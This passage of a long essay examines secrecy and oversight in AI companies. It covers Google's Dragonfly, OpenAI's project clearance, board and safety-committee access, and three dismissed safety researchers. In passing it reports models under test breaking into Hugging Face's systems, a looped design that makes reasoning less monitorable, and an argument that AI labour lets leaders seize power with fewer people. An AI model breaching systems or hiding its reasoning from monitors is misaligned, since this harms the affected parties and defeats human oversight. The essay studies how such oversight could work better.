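After the leak, a Senate committee asked Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, about Dragonfly. Poulson quotes him as saying he was "not clear on the contours of what is in scope". He may have been avoiding the question, but if he was telling the truth, he did not know the outline of a project that had been running for more than a year and had been in the newspapers for weeks.

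In December Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Dragonfly was an "internal effort" and that "at one point, we had over 100 people on it". The Intercept reported that its sources put the number at nearly 300. Fortune (2018) noted his careful wording that there were no plans to launch "right now". In July, before the leak, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had told the team to get the product ready, with a launch planned between January and April 2019. Pichai's answer could still have been accurate if Google had shelved the project since then, and the loss of the 265.com data suggests that it had.

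Some employees remained suspicious. In March 2019 they reported about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code since December, and Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019). At a Senate hearing that July, Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, was asked whether the company had abandoned the project. He replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript that Senator Hawley's office published with *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News (2019) that this was nothing new, but did not rule out a future censored search app.

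### Control of access is control of review

Reviewers can examine only what someone submits or what they find themselves. Whoever decides who may know about a project therefore has considerable control over its review, even if the company's rules give that person no authority over the reviewers.

The privacy team had the standing to object to the use of the 265.com data but did not know about it at first. When its members found out, they got it stopped. Zunger knew the design well enough to write a damning report, but he could not get it to the people who could act on it. A reviewer needs access both to the work and to someone who can act on the findings.

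The confidentiality rules also made it hard for Dragonfly engineers to appeal when they lost an argument. The government lawyers Pozen describes could take a lost argument to other officials, but an engineer who took one to a colleague outside the project risked being fired. The remaining options were to give up, resign or go to the press.

The 265.com episode does not prove that informed reviewers would have stopped Dragonfly sooner. By August 2018 journalists, senators and thousands of employees were watching, which gave executives reasons to give way that they had not had in 2017. The privacy team might well have lost the same argument in private, as Zunger seems to have lost his, but it could at least have made the argument if it had known about the problem.

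### When the work is a model

Google's defence was that the full review comes before launch. That timing works fairly well for a search engine, which can do little harm to the public until people use it, though the 265.com data was an exception. It works much less well for an AI model. Suppose Harbour, the imaginary team from earlier, finishes training its model in March. The company's programmers start using it in April, and the company plans a review in August and a public release in September. By the time of the review, the model has been writing the company's code for four months, and nobody outside Harbour has checked it. Thieves could have copied the weights at any time since March. If the company decides to keep the model for itself, the review never happens because there is no launch.

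An AI company therefore needs to review a model during training and again before deploying it inside the company. Meta's tests of Muse Spark checkpoints are a step in this direction. But early review does not solve the problem of access, because someone still has to tell the reviewers that the model exists.

In some ways an AI model is harder to hide from reviewers than Dragonfly was. The infrastructure staff who allocate the chips will know that something big is running, even if they do not know what it is. A reviewer who gets hold of the model can also test it without relying on the team's description. Testing the Dragonfly app would not have revealed what most concerned its reviewers, the government's access to search records, because that depended on where the servers were and who ran them.

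Colleagues are less likely to discover a dangerous AI model by accident than a censorship blacklist. Any Google engineer who found "human rights" on a blacklist could see what was wrong, but nobody can spot a danger by reading a model's weights. Even the people who trained the model may not know that it can help someone make a weapon until they test for it. AI companies also have a better reason than Google had to lock their files, because of the risk of theft.

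If the employee quoted earlier was right, Dragonfly's managers wanted to avoid objections. A team hiding from recruiters or spies may be happy to have its work checked. But whatever the reason for the secrecy, reviewers cannot test a model they have not been told about. At a company with formal project clearance, as OpenAI reportedly has, oversight depends heavily on whether reviewers can get clearance on their own authority or must ask the managers whose work they want to examine.

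## OpenAI's project clearance system

OpenAI staff call their project clearance system "information tenting". For each sensitive project, OpenAI "reads in" the people who need access, and only they can see its code and data and discuss it with one another. The Financial Times described the system in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, so most of what the public knows about it depends on their accounts.

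The rules cover conversation as well as files. In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, code-named Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees with clearance could discuss the project in shared parts of the office. They first had to confirm that a colleague was in the same tent, meaning also cleared for the project, according to the website Design & Reuse's summary of the newspaper's report.

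Anyone who hears the question "Are you in Strawberry?" learns that something called Strawberry exists. In Pozen's terms, that makes the secret shallower. An employee who isn't cleared for the project can at least ask a manager what Strawberry is, even if they're told they can't know.

Meta's TBD Lab is close to the reverse of this. Meta's employees knew what the lab was for but reportedly could not look up who was in it. Tenting restricts information about projects but leaves the people working on them visible. A privacy lawyer at OpenAI could presumably find a researcher and their manager on the organisation chart and message the researcher, but would get no answer about what the researcher was building. That lawyer is probably worse off than one at Meta, because it is fairly easy to get a list of names from a manager, but the lawyer would not know to ask about a project they had never heard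 of.

### Fingerprints and offline machines

Alongside the tents, OpenAI required fingerprint scans for some areas of its offices and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Its other internal systems had a "deny-by-default" rule that blocked connections to outside addresses unless someone had approved them. A thief who got into one of these systems could still read the weights, but would have no easy way to send them anywhere.

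OpenAI also tightened access to its data centres and vetted staff more strictly. It hired Dane Stuckey from the data company Palantir as chief information security officer and put Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, on its board.

Some of this was older than the newspaper's account might suggest. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024, already described a default block on outgoing connections from its research computers and an internal service called AccessManager, which handles requests to use sensitive files. Opening the storage that held unreleased weights required approval from more than one person, and the permission expired after a set time unless renewed. The aim was "least privilege", a security term for giving people only the access their work requires.

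### Spies, and the quarrel with DeepSeek

OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, but it moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and very capable model called R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to do this. DeepSeek did not comment on the accusation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) called OpenAI's anger ironic, since the company had trained its own models on a great deal of other people's work without asking. An unnamed person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to a newspaper report quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign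 spying threats*.

The dispute cannot be why OpenAI started tenting, because Strawberry had its tent months before R1 came out. Tents are also a poor defence against distillation. Anyone with accounts on the public service can distil a model without being an employee, getting help from one or having access to the weights. A company can close suspicious accounts, or hide the model's reasoning so that customers see only the final answer, but neither measure depends on which employees may talk about Strawberry. More likely, the dispute convinced OpenAI's executives that rivals would copy whatever they could reach, and made them more willing to accept the inconvenience of guarding everything else.

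The threat of spying is a much better justification for tenting. US authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. In 2023, an intruder gained access to internal discussions among OpenAI's researchers and other employees, but not to the code behind its systems. OpenAI nevertheless denied that any particular incident prompted the new measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. "We're investing heavily in our security and privacy programs," a spokesperson told the Financial Times, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

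### How much theft it prevents

Part of the case for compartmentalisation is that a secret is less likely to be exposed when fewer people can see it. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of selling secrets, giving in to blackmail or having a work account hacked. The chance that at least one person exposes a training method within a year is then about 26% if all 3,000 people at a company can see it, and about 2% if only 200 can.

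Real spies would shrink that gap, because they choose their targets. If they knew who the 200 were and concentrated on them, making each ten times as likely to be compromised, the chance would rise back to about 18%. Unlike a locked room, tenting makes this targeting harder, because an outsider with a list of OpenAI's researchers, perhaps from their public profiles, still can't tell which of them work on the project worth stealing.

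There is less evidence from practice, because nobody can count the thefts that a rule prevented, and a company may not know that its weights have been stolen. The 2023 intrusion supports the use of tents to some extent, since they would have limited what one intruder could learn from internal discussions. The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union's sources at Los Alamos worked where compartmentalisation was weakest, but they also had legitimate access to much of what they passed on.

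An employee cleared for a project can still steal information or leave the company. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta takes what they remember, including which ideas failed, and fingerprint scanners can't prevent that. Leaks to the press have also continued. In September 2026, the news site The Information revealed an important design feature of Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

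Even so, people worried about AI safety ought to take seriously the strongest argument for tenting, which is that it helps protect model weights from theft. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban offenders, but someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring or bans. The theft is also irreversible, because the company cannot recall every copy. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company's openness and careful testing would protect very few people once the weights were stolen.

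Specialists outside the companies broadly agree about limiting access. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recommended that AI companies reduce the number of people with access to them. Google DeepMind has tied the security recommendations in its safety framework to RAND's security levels, though it acknowledged when it introduced the framework in 2024 that stronger security might also slow innovation. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights.

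These measures restrict who can copy a very large file, and most researchers can do their jobs without copying it. A tent also restricts who can know about an idea. The security argument applies to ideas too, because a rival that learns a better training method can use it to build its own model. But restricting ideas hinders research much more, since researchers constantly need one another's ideas.

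### "Everything or nothing"

At first OpenAI drew the boundaries crudely. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. An infrastructure engineer reserving chips for a new model, for example, would need to know how much memory it will use. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the project team would have to either tell the engineer about the training method as well or leave the engineer to guess. Doing the first too often would spread secrets to people who don't need most of them, while guessing would slow the work. Insiders did complain that it had become harder for teams to collaborate.

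OpenAI later refined the system. The same person said that, over time, more employees were getting clearance for only what they needed. That sounds like smaller compartments within each project, so the engineer could get the memory figure and nothing else. This is a sensible fix, but somebody still has to decide what each person needs, and the people best placed to decide are usually the ones running the project.

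A week after the newspaper's report, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after about a year, published *Reflections on OpenAI* on his site, calv.info. He called the company "a very secretive place" and said he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He wrote that OpenAI, which uses the messaging service Slack for nearly everything, had a handful of workspaces with different permissions, and that it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely still. In *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, Gizmodo took this to mean that information inside the company was "strictly compartmentalized".

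French-Owen does not go that far in his own post. He attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny. Reporters kept breaking stories before the company had announced the news to its own staff, and people on Twitter ran automated accounts to spot new features. Inside the company, he found the teams unusually fluid. When his team on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date, two turned up the day after it asked. Before that, three or four different Codex prototypes had been circulating in the company, and employees knew enough about them to merge two teams and pick a direction. Much of the company's code sat in one enormous shared repository.

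These accounts can both be right, because French-Owen spent his last months on a product, while the newspaper's sources were talking about research such as o1, where a good idea is worth more to a rival. OpenAI was probably fairly open as a company but had several closed tents. French-Owen's post also gives a reason not to blame tents for every inefficiency. He came across about half a dozen separate pieces of code for jobs such as managing queues, and attributed the duplication to teams that preferred to build their own.

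### A safety researcher outside the tent

Nadia, a hypothetical safety researcher at OpenAI, specialises in monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs that it is about to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI is building a new model and has not cleared her to see confidential information about it. What she could check depends on how far the project has progressed.

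She could check almost nothing at the design stage, and Astra shows why that might matter. OpenAI built part of Astra as a "looped Transformer", in which one block of layers processes its own output several times before producing anything readable. An ordinary language model passes each piece of text through all its layers in turn and then produces more text, so a reasoning model leaves a written record. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, a looped model can match an ordinary model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, but some of its reasoning never becomes words. The design can therefore make a model harder to monitor, and it also makes the model harder to distil.

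Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible, and that the company cared deeply about being able to monitor that reasoning. Several of the worried experts accepted that Astra might be fine but feared that other companies would copy the method and take it further.

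It is not publicly known which of OpenAI's safety staff had clearance for Astra's design, and some of them may well have helped set the limit Pachocki described. But if Nadia had not been cleared, she would have learned about the design from the press, like everyone else, shortly before the model's release. She could have written a general paper on the dangers of looped models a year earlier without knowing that her colleagues were building one. An objection at the design stage takes a few weeks of argument, but acting on the same objection after training could mean discarding an extremely expensive model.

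During training, Nadia might guess from the demand for chips that a large run was under way, but she could not read the training data, see what behaviour the developers were rewarding or try out a checkpoint. If AccessManager still works as OpenAI described it in 2024, she could request access, provided she knew what to ask for. Her chances would then depend on who approved requests. If the project's own leaders did, she would be in the same position as Dragonfly's privacy reviewers, who needed the cooperation of the manager they were reviewing.

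OpenAI gives the widest access to a project during testing, including to people who don't work there. It has described giving outside testers secure access to early checkpoints and to versions of its models with fewer safeguards, and letting several organisations read the chain of thought directly. An evaluator from another organisation could therefore know more about the new model than Nadia does. She could still contribute without clearance by designing a test for a colleague inside the project to run, and the colleague could perhaps tell her the score. But a score is much less useful than the transcripts, because if the model did badly, she wouldn't know whether it had misunderstood the task or recognised that it was being tested, and she couldn't adjust the test and try again.

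By the time of release, people well above Nadia are making the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Nadia could send the group a memo, but without seeing the test results she could only tell it what to look for. Once the model was public, she could read the published safety report and experiment with the model like any other customer. If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, she might not be able to do either. Its 2026 framework applies the risk assessment to models it deploys externally, but only "in some cases" to those it deploys internally.

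She could also use the company's formal complaints procedure. OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy that January, which it says protects employees' right to raise issues including AI safety. But someone outside a tent would have difficulty finding anything definite to raise. She might also hesitate to look, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

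### Were safety staff cleared by default?

Nadia's position would be unusual if OpenAI routinely cleared its safety staff for every project, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it does. Some safety staff must get clearance for each major model, or the company could not test it before release. However, OpenAI could clear only a few testers late in the project and leave everyone else out.

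In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee wrote to the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people working at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes the person as saying they "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it or who was working on it. The complaint is about procedures, so it is not direct evidence about tents, and it comes from one unnamed person whose job the newsletter did not specify. A fast-growing company can also lose track of its promises without secrecy. Still, an employee who can't find out who is responsible for a safety test will have trouble noticing that nobody has run it.

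The way OpenAI organises its testers makes clearance more important. In August 2026 the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If Jain has clearance for every tent, she can see which projects exist and ask for the right specialists to join them. If she has to wait for each project's managers to clear her, her specialists can test only what those managers choose to bring them.

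The company has little security reason to make her wait. Even under least privilege, a safety reviewer needs access to what she is reviewing. In the earlier example, adding ten reviewers to a tent of 200 would raise the yearly chance of exposure from 1.98% to 2.08%. A company that found this increase too large could give one senior reviewer a list of every tent and let that person approve temporary access for others. AccessManager, as OpenAI described it, could already handle this. The company would only have to prevent a project's own managers from blocking the request.

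## OpenAI's oversight bodies and the dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's directors have authority over every tented project and over the executives who decide who gets access. They could order the company to clear a reviewer for any project, but only if they knew that the project existed and that the reviewer lacked access. One former director says her board lacked much more basic information.

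### What Helen Toner says the board did not know

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled the business that built its models. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, left the board.

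In May 2024, she said on a podcast, The TED AI Show, that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that he was disappointed to see her return to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust.

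This does not really answer Toner, because WilmerHale examined why the directors dismissed Altman, and she was describing what he had told them. Directors may well stop trusting a chief executive they think is misinforming them, even if they don't believe any particular product is dangerous.

The ChatGPT story is the best known of her examples but probably the least serious, since OpenAI expected a modest research preview and few boards approve every launch. The complaint about safety processes matters more, because directors are unlikely to learn about a skipped safety test from Twitter, as they can about a launch.

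In 2023, OpenAI's board used its heaviest penalty when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated five days later. The directors now also have a smaller power that is easier to use, which is to delay a model until someone produces the test results.

### The foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

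The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, lists the commitments and grades OpenAI on nearly all of them. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release.

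The committee used to be weaker. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to advise the board on his own company's safety. The present chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he has the right to observe the company board's meetings.

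Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held models up on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He recalled no pushback. Kolter's court testimony about his own committee is better evidence than a press release, though he did not publicly explain when or why the committee had requested the delays. At the least, his testimony means that the committee hears about models before their release and sometimes knows enough to ask for more data.

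It is much less clear what the committee sees before that final review. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Halting a release could not have prevented the break-in, but the committee's wider authority over development would have covered the testing.

### What critics and Congress asked

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, nor explained which decisions that right covers. It was unclear whether giving a project its own tent was a security matter that needed the committee's approval or routine management. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clarify this, because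 it predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

The critics also found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own, although the undertakings require the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and without staff to read documents for them, they presumably depend on summaries from the executives they oversee. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It was odd that he did not mention the foundation's oversight role, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe oversight.

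Kolter was then the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. The undertakings required a second within a year. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation met that requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI, who also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the restructuring, noted that still only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also members of the company's board, and called the appointment something of a PR move. The appointment was still useful, because Christiano once worked at OpenAI and founded the research centre from which METR later split off, so he probably knows better than most directors what an evaluator needs to see.

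On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked for answers by 24 September on when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The last question is based on the committee's 2024 role, which was to make recommendations. OpenAI could truthfully answer that it had rejected none, even if the committee had made none because it did not know about the breaches.

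OpenAI had already answered part of this by announcing that the committee would oversee its investigation. But that concerns the period after the incident, and it would be more informative to know when the committee first heard of a problem. If it knew about earlier failures before July, it either did not act or acted without much success. If it learned about them only when the incident became public, someone below it had decided what to report to it.

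In the House, Greg Casar of Texas had sent OpenAI questions on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. It had instead referred him to its technical presentation and blog post, and to the independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. But Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of those assessments and supplied data for only one week of the events, and he asked the company whether this was true and, if so, why.

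Blumenthal also complained that Astra was "less monitorable", citing a post on X by Tomek Korbak, who was then still a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three researchers were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

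Korbak worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and had been trying to find out why this had become harder with Astra. He was also the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the July incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for bad behaviour and worked on the same investigation. Wang was a programme manager who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had plenty of access to information, and the dispute is about how they used that access.

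In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the July incident. On 9 October it added that the three had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

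The researchers had published their side the day before, in a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (the employees who advise on catastrophic risks) and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They denied leaking the story about Astra's design to The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

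All three also wrote on X about why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

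### What neither side has shown

Only Korbak reports that OpenAI gave talking to METR as the reason for the dismissal, although people often say that all three researchers lost their jobs for it. The reason Wang was given has nothing to do with METR, if she has described it correctly, and the researchers' letter connects Balesni's sharing with work across several companies. OpenAI and the letter both treat the three dismissals as one case, but OpenAI could easily be right about one researcher and wrong about another.

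OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or messages it objects to, who received them or which rule the researchers allegedly broke. Nor has it shown that it would have dismissed other employees for doing the same. The researchers have not published the materials they shared, the text of the policy or any written permission. Both sides' silence is understandable, because a company that publishes its case against named former employees risks a lawsuit, and researchers accused of disclosing secrets can hardly clear themselves by publishing the documents. Readers therefore have only each side's general description, with no specific example to check it against.

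OpenAI says that the policies were clear, and the researchers say that their conduct was normal. Both descriptions may be accurate. If OpenAI's staff routinely sent things to outside evaluators without the approvals that a written policy required, the company could truthfully cite the policy against any of them, and the real reason for a particular dismissal would be something else. If few people did so, the researchers' appeal to the norms of the time is much weaker. An outsider would need to know how often other employees had done the same thing, and neither side has provided that information.

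The timing looks suspicious, because OpenAI dismissed Korbak a month after The Information's story about Astra and about three weeks after a senator cited one of his posts against the company. But he was also handling a lot of sensitive material in those weeks, which would have given him more chances to break a rule by accident.

OpenAI also seems to tolerate a good deal of criticism from its own staff. The researchers mention that 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition whose title uses a term they credit to Wang. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticise the company's strategy on X and have helped change its position on regulation. She interprets the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance has limits, which OpenAI denies. However, signing a petition reveals an opinion but no confidential information,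 so a company could welcome that kind of dissent and still be much stricter with employees who give outsiders the facts behind it.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety staff. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* goes through a podcast interview in which he told his side. He said he received an official warning for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, and when he asked for an example, he said, it named a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had checked it for sensitive information first, such sharing was normal, and OpenAI objected to a line about when it expected to build artificial general intelligence. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

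In both disputes, an employee removed what he considered sensitive, and OpenAI did not accept that this was enough. The company has a point, because a researcher who edits a document before sharing it decides alone what counts as a secret, and may not know why a harmless-looking line matters. The warning about the memo, if Aschenbrenner describes it correctly, is harder to defend, because the board was entitled to see anything in the company.

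### Knowing what is safe to share

Omar, an imaginary engineer, is the contact for an outside evaluator investigating a failure at his company. The evaluator asks why a monitoring system missed the failure. The short answer is that the system was switched off for that test. The full answer is that a new training method had made the system raise so many false alarms that the project's managers told staff to ignore it. The method is confidential, but the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and would learn much more from the full answer.

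If Omar's company has a written list of what he may share, he can check whether the training method is on it and, if not, ask for permission. Without a list he has to guess, and he may lose his job if he guesses wrong. Suppose he thinks each full answer carries a 1 in 200 chance of dismissal (an invented figure). An investigation can easily involve a hundred such questions, and answering them all fully would carry about a 39% chance of dismissal. He gains nothing from being helpful, so he will probably give the short answer every time. The evaluator will then correctly report that the monitoring system was off, but will not learn that the managers had stopped believing in it.

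The company can get this result without anyone threatening Omar. If a colleague in a similar job were dismissed without explanation, Omar's estimate would rise, and he couldn't tell which of his own habits to change. The dismissed researchers make this argument in their letter about their former colleagues, who they say are now "guessing where the line is". If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for something flagrant that they have left out, it could relieve most of that fear by privately telling its staff what the offence was. Forlini reports that the company sent an internal memo about the case, and staff may well know more than outsiders do.

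Written rules do not help enough if the wrong person applies them. Omar's request for permission might go to the managers who told everyone to ignore the monitoring system. They could refuse, correctly saying that the method is secret, and nobody could tell whether they were protecting the method or themselves. Scott Beaumont had this kind of control over Dragonfly's reviewers. Whistleblower law gives Omar limited help because it mostly protects reports to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, and an evaluator is usually neither.

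On the other side, OpenAI wrote in a statement of 9 October, quoted by ABC News, that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". The company was describing its work in general, but trust is especially important with outside evaluators. A company that lets evaluators read its source code and try out unfinished models has to rely on both its own employees and theirs to keep to the agreed limits. If each employee who deals with evaluators can widen the limits on his own judgement, the company's lawyers and security staff will want to narrow the access at the start. Strict handling of information may therefore allow a company to give evaluators broader access.

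That argument supports firm rules, but not unclear ones. A company could give its staff a list of what evaluators may see, and have someone outside the team under examination decide on anything else within, say, two days. Omar would then be safe if he asked first, and the company would have a clear case against him if he didn't.

The Safety and Security Committee would be a sensible place to send appeals and is best placed to settle the October dispute, so the researchers were right to write to it. It has authority over OpenAI's safety and security practices. It could read the investigation file in confidence, compare it with what other employees had shared, and tell employees whether the company had applied its rules evenly. But unless the committee has its own staff to interview the people involved, it would have to rely on the company's file.

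### The evaluators' agreements of November 2026

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. The others are Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

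Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. The team will cover training and internal use as well as testing, so it may see models that never reach the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own tests of how its models behave. Depending on the assessment, the visitors may get access to unfinished models, source code and training data, and may talk with the researchers responsible.

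That is still less than Altman promised on 12 September, when he pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four organisations are good choices but that the agreements fall short of the pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Other safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, under an accord it signed with the White House in September.

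OpenAI had already announced in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, one of seven principles described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Under the publication terms, according to Apollo (quoted by Mowshowitz), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

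Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. This gives someone in Omar's position some protection, because a careless remark to an evaluator will not be published on its own. But the company will often learn what its employees told the evaluators. If Omar mentions that the managers had told everyone to ignore the monitoring system, and Apollo wants to publish it, Apollo must either find another source or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The managers would probably hear of the request and could make a fair guess at who had talked.

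## What METR was shown at Anthropic and three other companies

METR had seen a good deal of unreleased work before OpenAI agreed to let METR staff in. In May 2026 it reported on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and from August to October a small METR team studied the pace of research at Anthropic. By then AI was doing a growing share of that research, which changes how many people a secluded team needs.

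### When AI supplies the labour

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post the month before, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. The 26% is much rougher than the 90% because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

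Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, that people who want to seize power have always needed others to do most of the work, and that soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI can do the work, the leaders need far fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people have to know. The paper is about seizing whole states, but the same reasoning applies to much smaller abuses, such as training a model in a way that the company's own policy forbids.

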